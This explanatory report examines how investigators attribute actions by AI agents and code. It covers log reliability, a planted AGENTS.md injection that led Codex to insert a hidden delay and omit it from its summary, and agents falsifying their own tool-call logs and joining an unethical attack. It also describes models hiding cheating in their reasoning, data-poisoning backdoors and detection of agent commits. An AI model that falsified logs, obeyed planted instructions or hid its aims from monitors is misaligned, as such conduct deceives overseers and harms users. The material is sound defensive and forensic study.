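| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Network and server logs | Which requests reached a machine, when, from which address and under which account | Whether a person or an agent chose to send them, and why |
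| Tool calls and their results | Which actions the agent requested and what came back | What a program did in the background after the agent started it |
| Messages | What one agent told or asked another | Whether the message was true, and whether the other agent acted on it |
| Stated reasoning | What the model wrote down before it acted | Whether this caused the action, and what the model left out |
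| Final report | What the agent told its user | Whether it happened |

Investigators learn most by connecting these records. METR could follow a message from the agent that wrote it to the agents that read it, and see what those agents did next. Even putting events in order took some work, because the transcripts gave approximate times only for the start and end of each run. METR estimated the times in between and compared its estimates with 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved.

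Tool-call records are usually the best evidence of an agent's actions, because the harness writes them rather than the model. In this case, however, some agents found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found such entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST".

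All the false entries METR found were small, obvious experiments, and the method required preparations that are visible earlier in the transcript. METR can't rule out subtler cases, since a successful falsification would be hard to see. In the "SPOOFTEST" case, the agent's reasoning mentions that the trick worked, which helps explain what happened. METR says the agents showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning, perhaps because they assumed the scorer would not read it.

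An agent should therefore have no way to change the log of its own actions. The usual method is to send each entry immediately to a separate machine that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone edit old ones. Some of the Hugging Face agents deleted log files on their own machines, but these were only local copies. The message board was less secure, because agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran it by 19 July, and OpenAI didn't copy it until 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages in any important way, but can't rule it out.

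Records can also disappear without anyone tampering with them. When OpenAI's systems reset an agent's machine, the most recent part of the agent's transcript was often lost. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks some outside process ended their runs, but doesn't know which.

Keeping logs also doesn't help much if nobody reads them in time. OpenAI's technical report says the automatic checks on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but they were not applied to this test. METR did not assess this claim, though it thinks one of the missing checks, a filter for hacking, would probably have blocked many of the actions. OpenAI now plans to monitor its research systems and its models' reasoning more closely.

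### Why replaying a run may give a different result

An agent given the same request twice may act differently each time, unlike the hidden instructions in the xz backdoor, which always did the same thing. One reason is that the harness normally picks each token at random from those to which the model assigns a high probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature zero the harness always takes the most likely token. In theory, the same prompt then produces the same text every time.

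In practice it often doesn't. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

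The cause is rounding. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example,

(10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 0.1 = 0.1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 0.1) = 0,

because 0.1 is too small to change a number as large as 10²⁰. A server handles several people's requests together, and the size of this group can change the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference decides which one comes first. The answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was.

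He and colleagues rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depends on the size of the group, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. This made the model slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. An operator can thus make a model's output repeatable by setting this up in advance, but investigators can't do so for a run that has already happened.

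Their experiment used one short prompt and no tools. In an agent's run, a single different word can lead to a different command and result, which may change everything that follows. The agent's surroundings also change. The Hugging Face agents were responding to messages from hundreds of other agents, and staff have since worked to secure the Medicare site. The model may also be unavailable. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, so METR couldn't run it.

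Comparing runs with and without the suspicious text, as suggested for EchoLeak, can still be useful. If the model joined an attack in 80 of 100 runs when its text included another agent's invitation, and in 20 of 100 when it didn't, the invitation would clearly have an effect, since each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points. The test shows what usually influences the model in that situation, but it can't prove what caused the model's behavior in the original run.

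### Whether stated reasoning shows the real cause

METR's account of motive relies heavily on what the agents wrote in their reasoning. Such text can be misleading. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always "(A)". The models then tended to choose "(A)" for new questions and give other reasons for it. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

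This result is now mainly of historical interest because it concerns GPT-3.5 and the first version of Claude. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) found a similar problem in models trained to reason at length. Researchers slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Newer models have replaced both, so we can't infer from these percentages how current models would score.

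A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that a model has much more difficulty hiding its aim when it needs written steps to do the task. Its experiments support this, although models got better at hiding with detailed help from people or with training. An attack that lasts for days and involves hundreds of agents needs a lot of written planning, so METR's material is more informative than a model's explanation of a multiple-choice answer. A small influence on one decision could still go unmentioned.

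Training can make the reasoning less reliable. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), OpenAI researchers penalised a model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer mentioned it in its reasoning. METR says OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning, which may be why the Hugging Face agents were so open. They wrote that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and over 90 per cent of those active on the board at the time joined anyway. Such admissions are hard to explain as attempts to look good. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour (Fortune, 2026).

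### Whose name the log records

The Medicare agent got in without an account, so the site had no account name to record. The Hugging Face agents used credentials that one of them had found exposed on the internet. A log of account names would list requests made with those credentials under their owners, who had nothing to do with the attack.

An agent that works under its user's account, as Copilot did when it read files, creates a more ordinary version of this problem. If the invoice agent signs in with an employee's password and the employee later denies sending a payment instruction, the mail server's log can't show which of them sent it. Authorship records in code repositories have a similar weakness.

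A partial solution is older than today's agents. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), an internet standard for access tokens, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, a program receives a token that makes it look exactly like the user. Under delegation, the token names both of them. A token for the invoice agent might contain:

```
{
  "sub":   "maria@example.com",
  "act":   { "sub": "invoice-agent-run-4821" },
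  "scope": "mail.read mail.send-to-accounts",
  "exp":   1791388800
}
```

Here `sub` names the user whose authority the agent is using, and `act` names the agent. `scope` lists what the agent may do, and `exp` is when the token expires. A server that records both names can distinguish Maria's own emails from those the agent sent for her, and can block the agent without blocking Maria. If the agent passes part of the work to another agent, the new token can name the second agent as the current actor and keep the first as a record of the chain.

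*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by South and colleagues, proposes extending such standards with one token that identifies the agent and another that records what the user has allowed it to do. In February 2026 NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It proposes a project to show how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents, but sets no requirements. It asks what information an agent's identity should contain and whether it should be permanent or last for one task. It also asks how to keep logs that nobody can alter, and how to connect each action to the person who authorised it.

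About 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on the same model, so the model's name would hardly have helped METR tell them apart. The agents had chosen their own names on the message board, and METR had to match messages to transcripts. A separate identity for each run would have made this easier, if the server had attached it to every message and had not let agents choose their own.

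Separate identities also don't stop an agent from using someone else's credentials. Some systems tie a token to a secret key that stays on one machine, so a copied token is useless elsewhere, but this works only if the server checks for the key. Even if the log correctly names both Maria and her agent, it doesn't show which email led the agent to act.

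## Code steered by someone else: a planted instruction file and poisoned training data

A project's history has the same gap as the log of Maria's agent. It can correctly record which developer asked for a change and which agent wrote it, but omit the text an outsider used to shape the code. The agent may have read that text in a file in the project folder while it worked, or a company may have trained the model on it long before.

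### A new greeting and a five-minute delay

Many projects keep a plain-text instruction file for coding agents, usually named AGENTS.md. It explains how the project is organised and which conventions to follow, so developers don't have to repeat this in every request. OpenAI's Codex can find these files anywhere in its working environment and treats them all as equally trusted, whether the maintainers wrote them, they came with an unverified plugin, or another program wrote them a minute ago.

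The chip maker NVIDIA has a red team, a group that attacks AI products to find their weaknesses. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, published in April 2026, describes the team's test of Codex. The team wrote a small program in the language Go that printed "Hello, World!" with the help of a library. The library was also the team's work, and it was malicious. A developer then asked Codex to change the greeting to "Hello OpenAI". The agent had no internet access during the task, which went as follows:

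1. Codex started work in a new, isolated environment and built the program, and in the process the library's code ran.
2. The library looked for a setting that exists in Codex's environment. On an ordinary computer it would have found none and done nothing unusual. Here it wrote an instruction file into the project folder.
3. Codex found the file and followed it. The file called for a five-minute delay at the start of the program, told the agent not to mention it, and claimed priority over the user's request.
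4. Codex added the delay, with a comment that asked any AI system summarising the change to leave the delay out.
5. Codex opened a pull request, and its summary did not mention the delay.

NVIDIA attributes the library's first run to the build step, but compiling a Go program doesn't run its libraries. The published library writes the file only when the program calls it, so something in the task must also have run the program.

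The project's history would contain only part of this sequence:

| Event | What the repository would record | Whom the history would name |
|---|---|---|
| A developer adds the library | Its name and version, in the list of dependencies | The developer |
| The library writes the instruction file | Nothing, because nobody adds the file to Git | Nobody |
| The agent reads the file | Nothing | Nobody |
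| The agent adds the delay | The new lines, including the comment | The developer, the agent or both, depending on the tool |
| The agent describes the change | A summary without the delay | The account that opened the pull request |
| A maintainer accepts the change | The merged code | The maintainer |

All these names would be correct, but none belongs to the person who wanted the delay. The library's author appears only indirectly, through the library's name. If the operator deletes the isolated environment after the task, the instruction file is deleted too. An investigator would then need the agent's transcript, which should contain the file's text because the model had to read it.

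The delay was easy to find. A reviewer who opened the diff, the list of changed lines, would have seen an instruction to wait five minutes and, just above it, a comment addressed to AI summarisers. The greeting had not changed, because the agent followed the planted file's order to ignore what the user wanted. Anyone who ran the program would have waited five minutes for the old greeting. The attack could succeed only if people accepted the change based on its summary.

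A real attacker would probably let the agent carry out the request too, and would choose a less obvious weakness. NVIDIA didn't test this and gives no success rate for the attack it did test. It credits the comment with keeping the delay out of the summary, but the instruction file also told the agent to keep quiet, so the test can't show which was responsible.

### Whether this adds anything to a malicious dependency

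NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked how it differed from an ordinary compromised dependency and whether a reviewer would see the change in the diff. On 19 August it concluded that the attack did not significantly increase the risk, and said it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls that conclusion "a fair assessment". A library that can run code in the build environment can already rewrite the project's files, and this one could have paused for five minutes itself whenever the program called it.

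The test is still useful, mainly because it shows where the harm ends up. If the delay were in the library's own code, removing the library would remove it. Here the delay is in the project's code, as part of a change that a developer requested, so it remains after the library is removed. The library could have edited the source file directly, but the agent or the reviewer might then have wondered about a change that nobody had made. With the instruction file, the agent made the change and wrote the misleading account of it.

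An agent can also adapt the attack. A fixed script inserts the same lines in every project, whereas an agent can read unfamiliar code and find a place where a weakness looks natural. NVIDIA raised this with OpenAI in July, along with the limits of checking diffs by hand. OpenAI replied that a malicious library could get the same help by contacting a language model over the internet. That is true on many machines, but the agent's internet access was off in NVIDIA's test, so the library probably couldn't reach an outside model, though it could still use Codex. Turning off internet access also didn't keep the delay inside the isolated environment, because the finished change had to leave it.

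OpenAI's reply holds only if the attacker already has a malicious dependency. Elad Meged's later attack on Codex did not need one, and it led OpenAI to describe the instruction file as untrusted input.

Some of the defences NVIDIA recommends would have helped little in its own test. Limiting which files an agent may write would not have stopped the library from writing the instruction file. Fixing the exact version of each dependency protects a project from later changes, but not from a library that was already malicious when the developer chose it. NVIDIA also suggests that security agents examine pull requests, because human reviewers are unlikely to keep up with the amount of code. Such an agent would read the same comment that may have misled the summary, and could be misled too.

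An alert for unexpected new files would have been more useful. A stricter harness would load only instruction files already committed to Git, and so would have ignored the planted file. An attacker could still propose a change to a committed instruction file, but the change would appear in a diff and in the history.

### Thompson's compiler

The planted file was ordinary text that anyone who looked in the folder at the right moment could have read. An outsider's influence is much harder to find if it is inside the tool that produces the code. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed this for compilers in his Turing Award lecture.

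The C compiler is written in C, so each version of the compiler translates the next. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, begins with a harmless consequence. Suppose programmers want the characters `\v` to stand for a vertical tab, whose code number is 11. They write 11 into the compiler's source, compile it and install the result. They can then replace the 11 in the source with `\v`, because the installed compiler already converts `\v` to 11. From then on, every new compiler gets the number from the previous one, and the source no longer contains it.

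Thompson used the same method to hide a backdoor:

1. He added code to the compiler that recognised the Unix login program and made it accept an extra password.
2. He added more code that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both additions into the result.
3. He compiled this version, installed it and removed both additions from the source.

Anyone who now compiles the compiler's clean source with the installed compiler gets another compiler with the backdoor, and that compiler puts the extra password into the login program. The backdoor doesn't appear in the source of either program. Thompson's moral was, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

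The original code for the attack is only 99 lines plus a 20-line script, according to *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (Cox, 2023). Russ Cox got the code from Thompson in 2023 and ran it on a simulated Unix system. From the same clean source, the unaltered compiler produced a 10,724-byte compiler and the altered one produced a 12,918-byte compiler.

Thompson also let another group at Bell Labs take a copy of the altered compiler. Wheeler (2010), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, writes that nobody ever detected the attack. Cox, who compared several tellings of the story, says that a bug in the backdoor made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself, and that the group noticed the growth and eventually ended up with a clean compiler. Thompson said in 2023 that the group had broken the backdoor without finding out what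 it was.

Tools other than the compiler can also spread a backdoor. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* uses `strip`, a utility that runs after the compiler, to carry one through the build of an entire Linux distribution. Because `strip` works on compiled programs, it can infect programs written in different languages and built with different compilers.

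### Where the comparison with a model holds

A coding model can put a developer in the position of Thompson's colleagues. The developer's request is harmless and every file in the project is clean, but the resulting code contains a weakness that came from the tool.

Thompson's compiler put the backdoor into machine code, which few people read, but a model writes source code, where reviewers can see the weakness. So Thompson's warning that no amount of source-level checking helps doesn't apply in the same way. But reviewers have to recognise the weakness, and McDanel (2025) points out in *Beyond Trusting Trust* that people may dismiss it as a model's mistake or as poor code. He adds that the model might produce it only in response to a particular cue, such as a certain copyright notice, so ordinary tests would miss it.

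A model is harder to inspect than a compiler. A compiler follows fixed logic, and an expert can take it apart to look for the extra instructions. Nobody can yet do this with a model. Even with a compiler, the search can be difficult, since according to Wheeler, Thompson also altered the program that displays machine code in readable form.

Compilers also allow a test that models do not. Write C(X) for the program that results when compiler X translates the source code of a suspect compiler A. Take an independent compiler B and check whether

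C(A) = C(C(B)), bit for bit.

A wasn't used to make C(B), so C(B) can't contain a backdoor that exists only in A. If A is clean, then A and C(B) come from the same source and should translate that source in the same way. If the two results match, either both are clean or both contain the same backdoor, and a shared backdoor is unlikely when A and B have separate origins. This method, called diverse double-compiling, requires builds that always give the same result. Cox notes that modern builds often don't, because they include details such as the current time or a folder name.

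Two language models will normally write different code for the same request, and both versions may be correct. McDanel therefore proposes a statistical comparison. Several models each write a solution, and the other models measure how surprising they find it. For a solution c with tokens w₁, …, wₙ and another model M, the measure is the average log probability:

L(c, M) = (1/n) Σ log P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁, M).

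The user keeps the solution with the highest average across the other models. McDanel says this assumes that the models don't share a weakness and that the malicious part is fairly large relative to the whole solution.

The second assumption is a serious problem. Suppose a program has 500 tokens, and another model gives 499 of them an average log probability of −0.3 and the remaining one a probability of one in a million, which is a log probability of −13.8. The average for the whole program falls only from −0.30 to −0.33, and a slightly unusual style could lower it just as much. Switching off a security check may take only a few tokens. McDanel's paper proposes the method but reports no experiments with it.

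Thompson's compiler also passed its backdoor on to its successors. A language model doesn't compile itself, but some experimental coding agents rewrite their own tools and instructions after each round of tests. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tried to corrupt three such agents through the tests alone. The most successful set required the agent to fetch pages from websites with untrusted certificates. A certificate lets a program check that it has reached the real site. The agent could pass these tests only by switching that check off.

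One of the three agents, Hyperagents, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and wrote itself new instructions that frequently switched off the check even in ordinary tasks that didn't call for it. Another, the Darwin Gödel Machine, did so only after the researchers had rewritten one of its internal prompts, which a real attacker could not do. The original prompt seems to have protected it by asking for general improvements instead of solutions to particular tasks. Most of the other weaknesses that Roesner and Kohno tried looked unpromising in early trials.

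Contamination often survived further rounds with clean tests, as Thompson's backdoor survived clean source code. But the attack was much less reliable than Thompson's, because its success depended on the model and the agent's design. It was also easier to inspect, because the harmful instructions were in readable prompts and tools, and the model's weights never changed.

### How many poisoned documents a model needs

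Companies train language models on enormous amounts of public text, and anyone can publish a web page that may become part of the training data. Data poisoning means planting text in that data to change how the model behaves. The attacker often wants to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the model's input contains a certain trigger phrase. Without the phrase, the model behaves normally.

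Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data at this stage of training, for example 0.1 per cent. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study led by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), giving the larger models proportionally more training text.

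The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among this text. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to train the models to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough for every size of model. For the largest models, 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 per cent. Reaching 0.1 per cent would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which may make up for the larger amount of clean text.

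They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Whether the poisoning worked depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

It is much less certain that 250 web pages could make a commercial coding agent write backdoors. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the finding extends to larger models or to backdoored code. Earlier work had found that writing backdoored code was a harder behaviour to plant. The study also did not test whether the backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor.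 An attacker must also get the documents into the training data, which Anthropic considers a bigger obstacle than writing 250 of them. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that a large amount of clean text protects a model by diluting the poison.

### Tracing bad code back to the training data

If a model produces a backdoor, its developer may want to know which training files were responsible. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a system for identifying those files in code completion, where a model suggests the next lines while a programmer types.

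The researchers collected 1,080,606 Python files from popular GitHub projects. From this pool they took 80,000 clean files and added 20 poisoned ones (140 for one type of attack), then fine-tuned a completion model on the mixture. When a prompt contained the trigger, the poisoned models produced the unsafe code in 17 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the attack. CodeTracer starts from one harmful completion and the prompt that led to it, and works in three stages:

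1. A language model, GPT-4.1, writes a structured description of the unsafe behaviour, ignoring details such as the names of variables. It also copies out the unsafe piece of code.
2. A smaller model turns this piece, and each function in the training files, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. CodeTracer ranks every file by its most similar function and keeps the top 500.
3. GPT-4.1 compares each of these 500 files with the description and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

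Scoring each file by its best match lets a harmful function stand out even when an attacker surrounds it with hundreds of lines of harmless code.

CodeTracer missed at most 3 per cent of the poisoned files in the main tests, while most of the ten competing methods missed more than half. A trace took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. When the researchers removed the flagged files from the training data, the attacks succeeded in no more than 3 per cent of cases. This is useful evidence because CodeTracer itself measures only similarity, not which files influenced the model.

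Gao and colleagues also tried to defeat their own system. When they padded the harmful functions with unrelated code, the system missed 5 per cent of the files. When they added comments telling the language model to ignore the harmful lines, it missed 2 per cent. NVIDIA's comment, which used a similar trick, may have been enough to produce a misleading summary, but a model that already has a description of what to look for seems harder to distract.

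The false alarms deserve more attention than the paper gives them. CodeTracer wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 clean files per test, which the paper rounds to a rate of zero because there were 80,000 clean files. But about 79,500 of the files in each trace never reach the third stage, so they count as correct without close examination. In every test with 20 poisoned files, more than half of the flagged files were clean. One test had 40 false alarms, which would leave an investigator with about 60 files to check. That is far fewer than 80,000, but only a third of them would be poisoned.

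Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* raises a related doubt. The study tested three kinds of unsafe code:

- filling in a web page template with unchecked input
- switching off certificate checks
- opening a network service to every connection on a machine

All three are common in ordinary code written without malicious intent. A low false-alarm rate therefore means little unless the clean files include plenty of such code. Gao and colleagues chose those files at random, so they did not control how many contained it. If a careless programmer and an attacker both switched off a certificate check, CodeTracer may be unable to distinguish the two files.

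Help Net Security also points out that GPT-4.1 both writes the description and judges the files. But the researchers got similar results with five other language models, including one from Meta, so the choice of model seems to matter less than the choice of clean files.

### Why users of closed models can't run the trace

CodeTracer needs the harmful completion and the complete set of fine-tuning files. Users have the completion, but companies with closed models don't release their training data, and many downloadable models also come without theirs. Gao and colleagues therefore designed the system for the company that trained the model, with users reporting bad code.

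A user who reports a backdoor therefore has to rely on the company's answer, as the Australian government relied on OpenAI's logs after the Medicare breach. The company would be investigating a fault in its own product, and it could reach the wrong conclusion even in good faith, because CodeTracer assumes that a backdoor caused the bad completion and that the user's report is honest. Even for the company, the method has so far worked only on fine-tuning data for code completion. The researchers leave agents to future work, and an agent's code also depends on everything the agent reads during a task.

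Users can at least compare runs with and without the instruction file and the suspicious library, as suggested for EchoLeak. But even if the delay disappears without them, the model may still be poisoned. If someone had poisoned it to respond to a phrase in the instruction file, removing the file would also remove the trigger, and the model would write normal code.

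## Telling agent commits from human ones

Investigators need to know that an agent wrote faulty code before they can look for a planted instruction file or a poisoned model behind it. They usually rely on a label in the project's history, either the agent's own account or a co-author trailer. Few projects keep any other record of who wrote what, so it is hard to tell how many agent commits have no label. A mathematics project from 2026 is an exception, because agents made all of its commits.

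### A project written entirely by agents

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents translated a long proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. The theorem is part of the proof of MIP\* = RE, the result that a referee can verify that a program finishes by questioning two powerful but untrusted parties that share quantum entanglement. Turing had proved that no procedure can decide for every program whether it finishes.

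By 24 June 2026 the project had 126,367 lines of Lean and 2,778 commits. People set the goals, settled disagreements with the published proof and audited the result, but language models wrote all the code and made every commit. The history gives a different impression:

| What the commit shows | Commits |
|---|---|
| An account named after an agent | 464 |
| A person's account, with a trailer that names an agent | 324 |
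| A person's account only | 1,990 |

Only 788 commits (28.4 per cent) carry an agent's name, so anyone relying on these labels would conclude that people did most of the work.

This happened because the agents ran on the developers' own computers early in the project, and Git by default took the author's name from each computer's settings. The team set up separate accounts and trailers only later. Agents also posted 782 replies to review comments through developers' accounts, so the discussions about the code have the same problem.

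The evidence that agents made every commit is the team's own statement. The team's records of model use, about 30 billion tokens, are consistent with it, but nothing in Git confirms that an agent made any of the 1,990 unlabelled commits.

### Why the proof doesn't depend on who wrote it

Lean has a core program, the kernel, that checks whether each proof establishes its stated theorem. It rejects an invalid step no matter who wrote it. The team also confirmed that the finished library contained no placeholders for missing proofs and that the main theorem relied only on three standard axioms of mathematics. A reader who trusts the kernel therefore doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the proof, or even know who they were.

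The kernel can't check whether the formal theorem matches the one in the paper, and several of the agents' mistakes were of this kind. The paper equates a sum over the edges of a graph with a matrix expression. An early formal draft defined the sum as that expression, so the equation was true by definition. An automated reviewer objected 29 days later. In another case, the formal statement assumed that an object existed when the proof was supposed to construct it.

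One of the people who wrote the published proof therefore audited the final theorem and, with the rest of the team, reviewed the definitions it relies on. The team would have needed to do this even if people had written the Lean code. The published proof also contained human errors, such as a lower limit for one parameter that was 400 times too small.

Few other programs come with an exact specification, so their reviewers depend more on knowing who or what wrote a change. Reviewers who know the author know whom they can ask about the change and which mistakes to expect.

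### How settings decide whether a label appears

The opposite error occurred in spring 2026 in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. Microsoft changed a default setting so that the editor added a commit trailer naming its AI tool Copilot as co-author. heise online's *WTF* explains that the setting covered any use of Copilot for a change, from completing a line to running an agent. But the trailer also appeared for developers who had switched off the AI features entirely, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft caught sneaking "Co-Authored-by Copilot" into VS Code commits*.

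The editor did not show the line in the window where developers write commit messages. Heise online reports that some developers deleted the line by hand and found it there again after publishing. Dmitriy Vasyura, the Microsoft developer who had approved the change, apologised and said that some customers expect such labels. Sourav Rudra, writing for the Linux news site It's FOSS, reports that the fix turned the default off again and corrected a bug that had caused the editor to label work done without Copilot.

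A false label can cause trouble for the person whose work it describes. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* quotes a developer who feared that the trailer would make it look as if they used AI tools their employer had not approved. The label is also awkward to remove, because correcting even one commit message changes the identifier of that commit and of every commit built on it. 3GPP's *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code* is a request by a mobile-phone standards body to make such a correction to a single commit.

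Other tools let users change or remove the label. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that Claude Code lets users replace its trailer with any text, and that users and administrators can switch off the trailer in Cursor, another coding tool. In VS Code, the default changed in three consecutive releases. A sudden rise in labelled commits may therefore reflect a new default rather than a change in how people work. Even an accurate trailer doesn't show whether the tool finished one line or wrote the whole change.

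### Searching for agents without labels

People may also disagree about whether an agent wrote an unlabelled change. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said they had used AI tools only to complete lines of code. None of the commits had an agent's label, and the public record doesn't show who was right.

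If agents write in a recognisable way, software could identify their commits from the content alone. To test this, Horikawa and colleagues collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 public GitHub repositories that were active both before and after coding agents appeared. The commits come from three 15-month periods. The last, June 2025 to August 2026, contains 169,761 commits with an agent's label and 2,654,096 that the study counts as human.

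The study identified Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google Jules by their own accounts, and Claude Code by its co-author trailer. It left out OpenAI's Codex because these rules could not identify its commits. After removing commits by ordinary bots, the researchers counted every commit without a recognised AI label as human. Claude Code made 83 per cent of the labelled agent commits, so the overall results mostly describe that tool.

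The researchers then hid the labels. They deleted lines that named an agent as author or linked to its website, and replaced any other mention of a tool's name with a placeholder. They trained several detectors on some of the repositories and tested them on others. The two main detectors work differently:

- XGBoost combines 32 measurements of each commit, such as the length of its message and the mix of file types it changes.
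- TF-IDF looks at the words in the message and the code, and gives a word more weight if it is common in that commit and rare elsewhere.

Each detector gives every commit a score. The usual measure of such scores is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen agent commit scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. XGBoost reached 0.792 and TF-IDF reached 0.859.

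A project that wants to flag agent commits must choose a minimum score, so an AUC of 0.859 isn't enough to show that a detector would be useful. With a minimum score chosen on separate data, TF-IDF had a recall of 0.497, meaning it flagged about half of the agent commits. Its precision was 0.332, meaning about two-thirds of the commits it flagged were labeled as human.

### Why most flagged commits are human

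The precision is low mainly because agent commits are rare. They made up 5.9 per cent of the commits in this test, or 590 in every 10,000. The detector's results for 10,000 commits would be roughly these:

| Label | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 293 | 297 | 590 |
| Human | 590 | 8,820 | 9,410 |
| Total | 883 | 9,117 | 10,000 |

The detector flags only 6.3 per cent of the human commits. But there are 16 times as many human commits as agent commits, so these false alarms outnumber the correct ones by two to one. (That there are also 590 of them is a coincidence.) In general, if π is the share of agent commits, r the recall and f the share of human commits that the detector wrongly flags, then

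precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

A detector with recall r = 0.497 and false-positive rate f = 0.063 would have a precision of 89 per cent in a project where agents make half of the commits, and 7 per cent in one where they make 1 per cent.

The study contains a real example of this effect. Horikawa and colleagues trained an XGBoost detector on commits from June 2025 and left it unchanged for the following 14 months. Over that time, the share of Claude Code commits in the test data grew from 0.3 to 10.8 per cent, and the detector's precision for them rose from 2.8 to 32 per cent. Its AUC stayed between 0.67 and 0.78, so it had not become much better at telling the commits apart. The detector never found more than 9.1 per cent of Claude Code's commits in any month.

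Overall accuracy would hide this. In the table above, the detector classifies 91 per cent of the commits correctly, but a program that labelled every commit human would classify 94 per cent correctly.

A weak detector can still help reviewers decide which commits to read first. Among the 1 per cent of commits with the highest XGBoost scores, 31.6 per cent came from agents, compared with about 6 per cent of all commits. But this group contains only 5.3 per cent of all agent commits. A high score also doesn't justify accusing anyone of hiding an agent's work.

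### What the detectors recognise

The length of the commit message is the most useful clue to whether an agent wrote a commit. In a typical repository, the median commit message from Claude Code has 73 words and the median human one has 10. When Horikawa and colleagues removed the measurements of the message, XGBoost's AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.645. A detector that used only three counts (words in the message, changed lines and changed files) reached 0.789, almost the same as with all 32 measurements.

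They therefore also compared agent and human commits from the same repository, month and programming language with messages and changes of similar size. In a further test, they removed one agent from the training data to see whether a detector could recognise an agent it had never seen. The AUCs for the two most common agents were as follows:

| Test | XGBoost | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, all commits | 0.786 | 0.860 |
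| Claude Code, commits of similar size | 0.543 | 0.600 |
| Claude Code, absent from training | 0.702 | 0.524 |
| Copilot, all commits | 0.824 | – |
| Copilot, commits of similar size | 0.692 | 0.737 |
| Copilot, absent from training | 0.706 | 0.630 |

Among commits of similar size, the detectors do little better than guessing for Claude Code. On these commits, TF-IDF applied only to the code has an AUC of 0.533 for Claude Code and 0.545 for Copilot. A developer could probably make an agent's commits much harder to detect by asking it to write short messages and split its work into small changes. A person who explains their work at length is more likely to be mistaken for an agent.

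Some of the signal for Copilot came from easily overlooked labels. Copilot's messages often include the line "Initial plan", and 85 per cent of a sample had a co-author trailer, compared with 6 per cent of human messages. When the researchers left these lines in, TF-IDF's AUC for Copilot commits of similar size rose from 0.737 to 0.907. A study that removes only the obvious labels may therefore report a writing style when its classifier is mostly detecting the remaining labels.

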